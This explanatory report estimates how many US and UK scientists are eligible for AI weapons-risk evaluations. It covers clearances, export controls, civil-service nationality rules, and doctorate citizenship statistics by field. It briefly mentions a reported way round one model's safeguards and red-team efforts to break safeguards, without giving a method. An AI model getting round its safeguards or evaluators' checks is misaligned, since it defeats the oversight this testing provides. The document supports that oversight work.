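# How many experts can be cleared to assess AI for weapons risk: nationality and vetting limits in the US and UK

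## What is being counted, and who counts as eligible?

A weapons-relevant assessment tests whether an artificial intelligence model gives a person real help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or with a serious cyberattack. AI companies run these tests on their own models. The US government runs them through CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which began as the AI Safety Institute, and the UK government runs them through the AI Security Institute (AISI). The tests require people who know the science as well as people who know AI, because a model's advice on a laboratory procedure can sound plausible but fail in practice.

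Some work assessing AI for weapons risk is open only to citizens, or only to people whom a government has approved to see classified information. Many scientists in the relevant fields come from abroad, so these rules reduce the number of eligible experts, though by less than it may first appear. Neither the US nor the UK government seems to publish a count of eligible experts. Any total is therefore an estimate, and making one requires distinguishing several groups that are easy to confuse.

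### What a domain expert does in an assessment

A domain expert is someone hired for knowledge of a subject such as virology, not AI. Much of the job is writing and checking questions. Specialists wrote and reviewed the Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, two exams on laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Experts also take the exams to provide a human score for comparison. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the median biologist scored below 31% on pathogen questions matched to their specialty, while the AI models tested scored between 48.3% and 61%. The comparison is loose because each biologist answered only part of the exam. Still, an exam on which every model beats the experts is of little use for telling a dangerous model from one that is only knowledgeable, which pushes testers toward harder material.

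Harder material usually requires longer answers. A computer can mark a multiple-choice question, but a written plan for an experiment must be marked by someone who can tell whether it would work, or at least with a marking scheme written by such a person.

Other experts run trials to see whether novices get further with an AI model than without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared 77 novices who had a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) with 76 who had only the internet. Both groups attempted the main laboratory steps for producing a virus from copied genetic material. Four people in the first group completed them, and five in the second. With so few successes, the results fit anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI raising it more than two and a half times. Growing cells was the only task with a significant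 difference, and only among participants who stayed for the whole study, 79.7% of whom succeeded with AI and 62.5% without. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones are much stronger. A trial like this takes a good deal of expert time, because experts have to choose the tasks, keep the laboratory safe and decide what counts as success.

Trials on computers are cheaper. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had two groups of participants. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy worked through written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. Another 47 people had technical backgrounds, and most of them did a single long programming task. The tasks came from eight existing tests, including the two exams above. Many studies can reuse one batch of expert questions in this way, which matters when experts are scarce.

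Experts also do threat modeling, which means working out the realistic routes to harm and where an AI model might remove an obstacle along each one. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*, a recruitment notice, lists this alongside running evaluations, building test sets and probing model safeguards. The team wants chemists, biologists and biosecurity specialists as well as machine learning researchers.

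### Why part of the work is classified

Open tests are deliberately limited. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score is evidence of worrying knowledge but not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. To test that ability more directly, a tester has to know which details matter most, such as which step held up a real weapons program or which published method does not work. Governments keep some of that information in classified files. A list of the most important details would also help a weapon maker, so a good test question and its correct answer may be as sensitive as anything in the files.

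Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), the US rulebook for contractors who handle secrets, defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and on the production of their nuclear material, unless the government has declassified it. A related category covers what the United States knows about other countries' nuclear programs. The manual has no such blanket category for biology or chemistry. Information in those fields becomes classified when an authorized official decides that its release could damage national security, so a good deal of useful testing can be done openly.

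Nuclear specialists at the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration began testing an Anthropic AI model in April 2024. *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (Axios, 2024) reports that Anthropic believed nobody had put a leading AI model into a top secret environment before. After a year of testing, the specialists listed warning signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, which used it to build an automatic filter. A few people with clearances did the secret part, and uncleared Anthropic staff could then work from the result.

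Classified testing has since become more common. CAISI's agreements with AI developers allow for tests in classified environments, and developers often hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the center. An executive order that President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026 also directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

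A security clearance is a government decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. The American levels are based on how much a leak could harm national security. Secret covers information whose release could cause serious damage, and Top Secret covers information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave damage". The Energy Department has its own system for nuclear matters. Its higher level, Q, gives access to Secret and Top Secret Restricted Data and requires about as thorough an investigation as a Top Secret clearance.

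The UK government's *National security vetting* describes two main higher levels of security clearance in Britain. Security Check (SC) allows regular, unsupervised access to SECRET material and occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET material. Officials check the applicant's criminal record, credit history and any Security Service files, and interview the applicant only in exceptional cases. Developed Vetting (DV) allows frequent, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material. It adds a full review of finances, a detailed interview and conversations with referees.

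### Six groups that are easy to confuse

Articles about the shortage of cleared scientists tend to switch between the following groups, which overlap but are all different.

- Foreign-born people come from outside the country, whatever passport they now hold. U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Foreign-Born* puts it more exactly as anyone who was not a US citizen at birth. That takes in naturalized citizens (immigrants who have since become citizens) and leaves out a child born in Lyon to an American parent.
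- Non-citizens live in the country as permanent or temporary residents without its citizenship.
- US persons are a category in export-control law. Boston College's *Key Definitions* gives the working list: citizens, permanent residents, refugees, people with asylum and a few other protected groups. The formal wording is in Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign person* (2024). The category matters because showing controlled technical data to anyone outside it counts as an export, even in a laboratory in Ohio.
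- Citizens hold the country's citizenship, by birth or by naturalization.
- Clearable people could obtain a clearance if an employer or agency sponsored them.
- Cleared people hold a clearance now.

The contractor manual in the Code of Federal Regulations also defines "U.S. person", and its definition mentions citizens and permanent residents but not refugees.

Whether a clearable expert is actually cleared depends partly on paperwork and partly on their job. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the US conditions. An applicant must be a US citizen, and a government agency must sponsor them for a post that requires classified access. An official called an adjudicator must then find them eligible. Even then, they can see classified information only if they need that particular information, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have had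 any required security briefing. Since nobody can apply without a sponsor, the government has never vetted most of the scientists who might be clearable, and the size of that group has to be inferred from the outcomes for people it has vetted.

Foreign-born people, non-citizens and people who are not US persons are overlapping but different groups. Inés, a hypothetical chemist, grows up in Chile and moves to Texas on a student visa to do a doctorate. At that point she belongs to all three groups, and because she is not a US person, a laboratory may need an export license before it can show her controlled weapons data.

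Some years later Inés becomes a permanent resident. She is now a US person, so she can take jobs that export rules had closed to her. But she is still not a citizen, and non-citizens do not qualify for a clearance, according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that runs most US background checks. The one narrow exception is the Limited Access Authorization, which an agency may grant when a non-citizen has a rare skill that a contract urgently needs and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. It goes no higher than Secret, lasts only as long as one project and never covers Restricted Data, so it would not let her test a model on nuclear weapon design.

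Once Inés naturalizes, she is no longer a foreign national. Her naturalization certificate is acceptable proof of citizenship under the Energy Department rules summarized in Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE Clearance Topics of Interest*. She may keep her Chilean passport, since dual citizens can apply. She would have to report her mother in Santiago as a foreign contact on the vetting form, and an adjudicator would weigh that tie. She could probably be cleared, but nobody will know until she has a sponsor.

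Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, hires a chemist, and the Energy Department grants her a Q clearance. Five years later she leaves for a university post with no classified work, and the department ends the clearance as a routine step. She no longer appears in any count of cleared chemists, though she knows as much as before.

| Stage | Foreign-born | Non-citizen | US person | Citizen | Clearable | Cleared |
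|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student on a visa | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Permanent resident | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Naturalized, no sponsor yet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Weapons laboratory, with a Q | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| University, clearance ended | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |

The first column never changes, which is why the foreign-born share of a field is not the share that the rules exclude. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists, 500 of them foreign-born, and 300 of those 500 have naturalized. A writer who treats "foreign-born" as "ineligible" would strike out half the field. The citizenship rule in fact strikes out 200 people, or a fifth. (These numbers are invented.)

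The UK would assess Inés differently. Applicants for the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) chemical and biological team must qualify for Developed Vetting (DV), and to apply for DV they must have lived in the UK for at least five of the past ten years. A Chilean who has worked in Leeds for six years could therefore meet the residence rule, while a British chemist just back from six years in Boston could not. AISI says it may be able to offer roles to people of any nationality, but a separate rule limits some government jobs, known as reserved posts, to UK nationals.

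### The funnel estimate

With the groups separated, the arithmetic is simple. A funnel estimate begins with everyone in a field and multiplies by the share that passes each condition in turn:

pool = starting headcount × citizen share × share that passes vetting × share willing × share with the relevant skill

Each share has to describe the people left after the previous step. The vetting share, for example, is the share of citizens who would pass, not of all scientists. Willingness and skill can also be correlated. Chemists who once worked at a weapons laboratory may be both more willing than most and more likely to have the right skill. If so, multiplying the averages for the whole field would underestimate the pool. For the UK, a combined nationality and residence term replaces the citizen share.

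Suppose, again using invented figures, that 80% of 1,000 chemists are citizens, 95% of those would pass vetting, 20% of those would take the work, and 25% of the willing have the skill. The pool is then 38 people. Raising the citizen share to 85% adds only about two people, but the pool falls to 19 if the willing share is 10% and rises to 76 if it is 40%.

The evidence is strongest for the factors that affect the estimate least. US headcounts and citizen shares come from federal surveys, chiefly the Survey of Doctorate Recipients (SDR), which covers people with US research doctorates in science, engineering and health. Some agencies publish how often they refuse clearances, but those rates cover people whom an employer had already chosen and sponsored, and rates for scientists in general may differ. There seem to be no suitable published figures for willingness or relevant skill, so any number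 used for either is an assumption.

The formula omits waiting time because a delay does not permanently exclude anyone, but waiting time does affect how many people can start work on a given day. Walsh and colleagues put the wait for a US clearance at several months or longer, so a laboratory that needs a tester next month can use only people who are already cleared.

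## Which AI assessment work requires citizenship or a clearance?

The citizen share in the funnel estimate matters only for work that is closed to non-citizens, and no single law defines which work that is. In the US, eligibility mostly depends on whether a tester must see classified information and whether the tester is a federal employee. In the UK, employers set nationality and vetting conditions for each post.

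### Cyber tests in the United States

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026, Section 3). The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic intelligence, decides which models cross it after consulting the National Cyber Director and several other officials.

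The same section calls for a voluntary framework under which AI developers can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out turning the framework into a compulsory license.

The citizenship restriction comes from classification; the order itself does not mention citizenship. Anyone who writes secret test items, sees the threshold or reads the full results needs a clearance, which non-citizens cannot get, apart from the narrow Limited Access Authorization. A Canadian security researcher with a green card is therefore excluded from this work regardless of her expertise. An American without a sponsor is also excluded, but could become eligible if an agency or contractor took him on. Agencies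 may share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some findings could reach people without clearances if officials write them up at a lower classification level.

How the process runs in practice is mostly unknown. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would directly affect Britain, since AISI tests American models before release.

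Only companies in the process get details of the White House's AI model evaluation framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended a briefing on August 4, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The article also quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit. Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) describes the suit and complaints about how little the agencies had disclosed.

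Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some details of the framework from people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying files, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly. Agencies would keep the models in high-security environments and log who opens them, and employees would have limited access during the 30 days. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review. The access rules may include a nationality condition beyond the clearance requirement, but this is unclear from the public accounts.

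It is also unclear how much testing has taken place. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry event that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he did not name the companies or say whether any had handed over an unreleased system. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks did not establish that the program was fully running.

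Experts outside government have no defined role in this work. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order leaves unclear which organizations should do technical work such as building the benchmarks. In October Mingyan Liu proposed an answer in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centers, which are independent institutions that work for the government under long-term agreements. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and suitable staff and do not depend on money from AI developers. The proposal would probably widen the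 group of assessors without relaxing the citizenship condition, since anyone checking a classified benchmark would still have to see it.

Some federal cyber testing remains unclassified. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center the lead on unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote about reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (*CAISI Letter*, Senator Budd's office, 2026). But the center has since posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16 for anyone to download.

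### Nuclear tests and Restricted Data

Nuclear work has the strictest rule because Restricted Data, unlike secrets in biology or chemistry, is classified without an official having to decide that it should be. On a plain reading of the definition, a physicist's new calculation about a warhead is Restricted Data as soon as she writes it down. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the courts have never settled how far the idea applies to work that private citizens do without government help.

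This limits what an uncleared nuclear expert can contribute. She can write questions from declassified reports and textbooks, but a question about a detail that is still secret can reveal classified information, and so can marking the answer. If an AI model assembles five possible designs from public material and a former weapons designer picks the one that would work, his choice reveals something the public material did not.

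The Energy Department's L clearance ranks below its Q clearance and does not give access to Secret Restricted Data. Applicants for either are normally US citizens. A non-citizen with a rare skill might get a Limited Access Authorization for an ordinary Secret contract, but that authorization never covers Restricted Data. A British specialist could see some American nuclear weapons information, which the two governments have exchanged under a treaty since 1958, but only as part of her government's work.

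The department's tests of an Anthropic model began in April 2024, and later arrangements could bring in more developers. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in testing under the agreements it announced on May 5, 2026, and that they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of agency experts. CAISI also coordinates its evaluations with the Energy Department. On June 5, Trump signed another directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told the Energy Secretary and the heads of defense and intelligence agencies to work with industry on protecting data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that this work could include joint testing. There seems to be no public count of the specialists who do the nuclear work.

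### Federal jobs and visiting researchers

CAISSI's unclassified evaluations need no clearance, but a permanent job there may still require citizenship. Since 1976, under an executive order by President Gerald Ford, only US citizens and non-citizen nationals, who come mostly from American Samoa, have been able to compete for posts in the competitive service, the part of the federal civil service that hires through open competition. An agency may appoint a non-citizen if it cannot find a qualified citizen, although Congress separately restricts the use of federal money to pay non-citizens. Inés, the Chilean chemist from the earlier example, could have joined an AI company's red team, which attacks the company's own model to find weaknesses, as soon as she got her green card. To compete for an ordinary federal post, she would have had to wait until she naturalized.

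Many foreign scientists at NIST are graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) reported in February that NIST planned to limit many international researchers to three years. Until then, graduate students could stay for a whole doctorate, and postdocs often stayed as long as their projects needed. A science doctorate takes five to seven years, so one NIST source said the cap "basically bans all foreign national grad students". More than half the students and postdocs in the source's group were foreign nationals, and all of them were planning to leave.

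In its first public statement, NIST described its policy for foreign researchers as a safeguard for American science and did not address the scientists' worries, Boulder Reporting Lab reported. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and April McClain Delaney demanded an explanation on February 20, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Science Democrats Concerned Over Reports of Problematic NIST Policy for Foreign Researchers* (2026).

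Several people told Physics Today that they had heard as early as January of a plan to introduce the limits in three steps, with reviews beginning in late March (Feder, 2026). An outside collaborator described group leaders losing eight or more team members, the magazine reported. Boulder Reporting Lab found that NIST later stopped changing contracts but did not restore the original end dates of those it had already changed.

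These reports concern measurement science, and it is unclear whether the cap applied to CAISI, which is also part of NIST. The effect on AI testing may be indirect, because a foreign postdoc in chemistry or computing who might have spent some time on an open evaluation has less reason to come to NIST.

### Export controls and the wider US-person test

Export controls apply to private companies and universities as well as government, and they use a looser test than clearances do. Lawyers call it a "deemed export" when someone shows controlled technical data to a foreign person inside the country, as described earlier. The State Department's arms regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and related technical data, while the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian technology with possible military uses. Under the EAR, a deemed export means releasing technology or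 source code, the human-readable text of a program, to a foreign person in the United States. Berkeley Lab's *Above EAR99* quotes the definition, which excludes object code, the compiled version that a computer runs.

The Commerce rule exempts US persons but applies to everyone else, including tourists, students, visiting professors and diplomats, according to the *Deemed Exports FAQs* from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau says some deemed exports don't need a license, depending on the technology and the country. Much ordinary technology falls into a residual category, EAR99, which rarely needs one.

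The two sets of rules also treat past citizenships differently, according to Boston College. If a chemist born in Iran became a Canadian citizen and now works in Boston on a temporary visa, showing her controlled technology counts under the EAR as an export to Canada, her most recent country of citizenship. Under the arms regulations, it counts as an export to every country where she has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residence, including Iran. An employer who wants her to mark answers about a listed chemical agent would therefore need to know which regulations apply to work out which countries' restrictions she faces.

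The wider test suits the purpose of export controls, which is to stop technology from reaching other countries. For this purpose, the law treats people who have settled or taken refuge in the United States like citizens. An adjudicator deciding on a clearance has a different task, which is to judge whether one person is trustworthy. The list of people exempt from export controls comes from 8 U.S.C. 1324b, a section of immigration law that also forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status. An AI company that hired only citizens for its chemistry red team could break that law, unless another law or a government contract required citizens. Permanent residents therefore remain eligible for most company work.

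On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls in a way that could have shut out many testers. It told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government was reacting to a reported method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone.

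AISI was one of several bodies that tested those safeguards before the launch. As worded, a ban on all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States would have covered AISI's staff, who work for an allied government.

Accounts of the directive appear to differ on whether it covers permanent residents. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a ban on "foreign persons", a term that normally excludes green card holders. Fortune (2026) described it as covering Anthropic's non-citizen employees, which would include them. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared. That article called the order's breadth unprecedented. Commerce had used similar private letters before, mostly to require licenses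 for dealings with particular foreign buyers of chips and chipmaking equipment.

The directive also conflicted with Commerce's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought Commerce lacked the power to do so. If the directive's interpretation stood, a tester on a student visa might need a license to type questions into a controlled model, even if every question came from a public exam.

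The ban was short. On June 26 Commerce exempted the foreign staff of Anthropic and of certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5, and on June 30 it ended the directive (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). The ban therefore does not affect the size of today's pool, but it showed that a company's foreign testers can lose access within hours.

### Chemical, biological and cyber posts in the UK

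In Britain, the conditions depend more on the post than on the subject. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) general recruitment notice for its chemical and biological team makes appointment conditional on passing Developed Vetting (DV), and staff must keep the clearance for as long as they work there. This applies to machine learning researchers, biologists, people who build test sets and people who study threats. Applicants do not need to hold DV already, because AISI sponsors them. The notice sets no nationality condition for the team, so a foreign chemist who meets the residence rule can apply, though she may not pass vetting.

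One engineering job on the same team has a tighter nationality rule but may need less vetting. The AI Security Institute's *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* advertises a reserved post, open only to UK nationals, including those with another nationality. The engineer needs Security Check (SC) clearance and may later need DV. The engineer builds the software that the team's researchers use to run experiments, and needs no training in biology. AISI does not say why the post is reserved, but one possible reason is that whoever maintains a shared platform may be able to see everything on it.

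Both notices end with the same standard paragraph, which encourages people of any nationality to apply. That paragraph is wrong for the engineering job, as a more specific line further up the notice shows. Anyone using job advertisements to count eligible experts needs to check for such lines.

The institute is more open elsewhere. The AI Security Institute (AISI) careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, offers technical roles and visa sponsorship to people of almost all nationalities. Vetting varies by role, and some roles need none. Non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain (permission to live in the UK permanently) or EU settled status. An American programmer could therefore find it easier to join AISI than an American policy analyst would. The careers page and the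 notices also give different residence periods for DV, from five of the past ten years to ten years or more.

The strictest British conditions apply to a cyber job outside the civil service. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, advertised for an Offensive Security Researcher to design and run controlled experiments on new hacking techniques and find out what AI lets attackers do. The post is part of the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a government-backed program. Applicants had to be eligible for DV, and the institute would not process an application unless the cover letter gave the applicant's current nationality, nationality at birth, any other nationality, residence over the past ten years, and country, county and town of birth.

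The institute says its partners impose security restrictions on such roles. A person's nationality, past nationalities, foreign connections and place of birth can limit eligibility. A biologist who left India as a child and has held only a British passport for thirty years might therefore face a question that a UK-born colleague does not. American citizenship rules treat naturalized and native-born citizens alike, though an adjudicator may later ask about relatives abroad. For British defense work, counting passport holders could overstate the number of eligible experts, and the institute does not publish which countries of birth cause difficulty or how often.

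### What stays open

Much assessment work needs neither citizenship nor a clearance. AI companies choose their own testers and can employ people from anywhere, within the limits of export controls, immigration law and their own security policies. For Anthropic's Fable 5, the US government, AISI, several private organizations and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. Export controls don't cover published information, so a foreign virologist in the US can write and mark questions based on journal articles without a license.

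Public benchmarks are open in the same way. In June the testing company Irregular, which works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, released a new cyber benchmark. Anthropic was also creating a shared standard with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others for judging how much harm a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) could do, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). People outside the US can also help shape official methods. CAISI is taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help an AI system gives someone attempting a task, according to NIST.

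Open-weight models are the most accessible because anyone can download and run them. A researcher in Toronto or Manchester can test one without asking its developer or a government for access. The White House left these models out of its framework, and people briefed on the text told Axios that it says the administration does not intend to restrict them once released. But results on a weaker open model may understate what the best closed models can do, and the classified process is for the closed models.

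The table groups the main kinds of work by the rule that applies to each, as of late 2026. "Uncleared" includes people who could get a clearance but have no sponsor.

| Task | Rule | Who is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Classified US cyber benchmarks (Executive Order 14409, June 2026) | Security clearance | Non-citizens, with rare exceptions; uncleared citizens |
| CAISSI tests in classified settings (agreements of May 2026) | Security clearance | Non-citizens, with rare exceptions; uncleared citizens |
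| Tests using secret nuclear weapon data | Q clearance for Secret and Top Secret Restricted Data | Non-citizens, apart from exchanges between governments; uncleared citizens |
| Competitive US civil service post, even on unclassified tests (1976 order) | US citizen or national | Permanent residents and visa holders, unless no qualified citizen is available |
| Student or postdoctoral research at NIST | Three-year cap reported in February 2026, later partly halted | Foreign researchers whose projects need longer |
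| Private US work with controlled technical data | US person, or a license where the rules require one | Visa holders whose employer lacks a required license |
| AISI chemical and biological team (general recruitment notice) | DV | People who fail vetting or lack the UK residence |
| AISI software engineer for that team | UK national, with SC and possibly DV | All other nationalities; people who fail vetting |
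| Other AISI technical roles | Varies by post | Very few people by nationality |
| Turing Institute offensive security (June 2026) | Eligible for DV, plus partners' restrictions | Some people by nationality, birthplace or foreign ties |
| Company red-teaming on unrestricted material | Employer's own policy | Nobody by citizenship rule |
| Public benchmarks and open-weight models | None | Nobody |

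## How many US doctoral scientists in the relevant fields are citizens?

In February 2023, 908,700 people with an American research doctorate in science, engineering or health had a job and lived in the United States, and 774,700 of them (85%) were citizens. The share is 93% in microbiology but only 67% in computer science, so a citizenship rule shrinks the pool of experts far more for some kinds of assessment than for others.

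These figures come from the Survey of Doctorate Recipients (SDR), which the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation, runs every two years. For the 2023 round, NCSES sampled 125,262 people from its register of doctorates earned at American universities, and 80,143 of them completed the survey, according to NCSES's *Survey of Doctorate Recipients* (2025). Of those, 71,161 lived in the US, and NCSES weighted their answers to represent all such doctorate holders living in the country. Each person counts under the field of their first American doctorate, whatever work they do now.

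### Citizens in four fields

NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate* divides each field into native-born citizens, naturalized citizens, permanent residents and temporary residents. The SDR has no row for virology or computer security. The nearest rows are microbiological sciences and computer science, but computer science is a poor match for computer security, for reasons given below.

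| Field of doctorate | Employed, living in the US | Native-born citizens | Naturalized citizens | Permanent residents | Temporary residents | Citizens ÷ employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiological sciences | 15,600 | 11,650 | 2,750 | 700 | 450 | 14,450 ÷ 15,600 = 93% |
| Chemistry except biochemistry | 69,150 | 43,900 | 15,600 | 6,450 | 3,150 | 59,550 ÷ 69,150 = 86% |
| Computer science | 31,050 | 10,850 | 10,050 | 7,350 | 2,800 | 20,900 ÷ 31,050 = 67% |
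| Nuclear engineering | 3,400 | 2,000 | 950 | 350 | 100 | 2,950 ÷ 3,400 = 87% |

NCSES rounds every count to the nearest 50, so some rows do not add up exactly.

The last column gives the citizen share used in the funnel estimate. Applying that share leaves a large group in every field except nuclear engineering, which is small to begin with. Physicists also design nuclear weapons, so nuclear engineering covers only part of the relevant expertise. Physics has 43,050 employed doctorate holders, of whom 35,550 (83%) are citizens.

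Among doctoral scientists who are US citizens, the naturalized share is 19% in microbiology, 26% in chemistry, 32% in nuclear engineering and 48% in computer science. Of these fields, computer science is therefore where it matters most whether adjudicators clear naturalized citizens as often as native-born ones.

### The foreign-born share and the excluded share

The SDR can be used to measure how far the foreign-born share of a field overstates the share that a citizenship rule excludes. For each field, the first column of the table below gives the share who are not native-born citizens, the second gives the share who are not citizens, and the third gives the share who are temporary residents, roughly the people that export controls treat as foreign.

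| Field of doctorate | Not native-born citizens | Non-citizens | Temporary residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiological sciences | 25% | 7% | 3% |
| Immunology | 32% | 11% | 3% |
| Biochemistry | 34% | 13% | 3% |
| Chemistry except biochemistry | 36% | 14% | 5% |
| Chemical engineering | 54% | 20% | 5% |
| Computer science | 65% | 33% | 9% |
| Computer engineering | 76% | 37% | 9% |
| Nuclear engineering | 41% | 13% | 3% |
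| Physics | 47% | 17% | 5% |
| All fields | 38% | 15% | 4% |

A citizens-only rule excludes fewer scientists than the number of immigrants suggests, because many immigrants are citizens. It excludes 1,150 of the 3,900 immigrants in microbiology, 9,600 of the 25,200 in chemistry and 10,150 of the 20,200 in computer science. The 10,150 excluded in computer science are a third of the field.

Immigrant scientists are more likely to be citizens in fields where they have had time to naturalize. Seven in ten immigrant microbiologists are citizens, compared with about half of immigrant computer scientists.

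Export controls exclude far fewer people than a citizenship rule does. Most non-citizens with American doctorates are permanent residents (94,750 of 134,000), who count as US persons. A company that wants chemists to mark answers containing controlled technical data could therefore consider about 95% of the field without needing export licenses. If the chemists must also see classified information, it could consider only the 86% who are citizens. The share affected by export controls may be slightly lower than the table suggests, because the people NCSES counts as temporary residents could include some with asylum or refugee status, who are also US persons.

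The share of non-citizens also varies by field. It is 12% among organic chemists, who know how to make a compound in a flask, and 20% among chemical engineers, who know how to make it by the ton. A citizenship requirement would therefore exclude a larger share of the experts needed to assess whether an AI model could help someone scale up production than of those needed to assess laboratory synthesis.

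All of these figures are estimates from a sample, and the smaller ones are imprecise. NCSES gives a standard error for each count, which measures how far the estimate might be from the true number by chance. The estimate of 1,150 non-citizen microbiologists has a standard error of 175, so the true number is probably between about 800 and 1,500, or 5% to 10% of the field. The estimate of 450 non-citizen nuclear engineers has a standard error of 75, which gives a range of about 9% to 18%. Computer science has a larger sample of non-citizens and a narrower range, from 30% to 36%. All of these ranges are well below the foreign-born shares, so sampling error does not change the main result.

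About 6.6% of the people who completed the survey did not give their citizenship, and NCSES filled the gaps statistically, mostly by using answers from similar respondents. The share of missing answers is nearly as large as the 7% non-citizen share in microbiology. NCSES also adjusts its weights so that the sample matches the known population on citizenship, field and birthplace, which should limit the error, but the microbiology figure is still less certain than its standard error implies.

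### Most non-citizens earned their doctorates recently

Whether a doctoral scientist in the US is a citizen depends heavily on how long ago they finished their doctorate. NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by selected demographic characteristics* gives the breakdown for all fields combined.

| Years since doctorate | Employed, living in the US | Native-born citizens | Naturalized citizens | Non-citizens |
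|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 143,600 | 57% | 8% | 35% |
| 6–10 | 169,900 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| 11–15 | 146,200 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 16–20 | 117,750 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| 21–25 | 105,200 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| More than 25 | 226,050 | 70% | 28% | 2% |

Over the first 20 years after the doctorate, the native-born share hardly changes, while the non-citizen share falls from 35% to 8% and the naturalized share rises from 8% to 35%. The most likely explanation is that immigrants arrive as students, get green cards and eventually become citizens. Temporary residents made up 27,800 of the 50,350 non-citizens in the newest group, but only 8,250 of the 44,350 who were 6 to 10 years past the doctorate.

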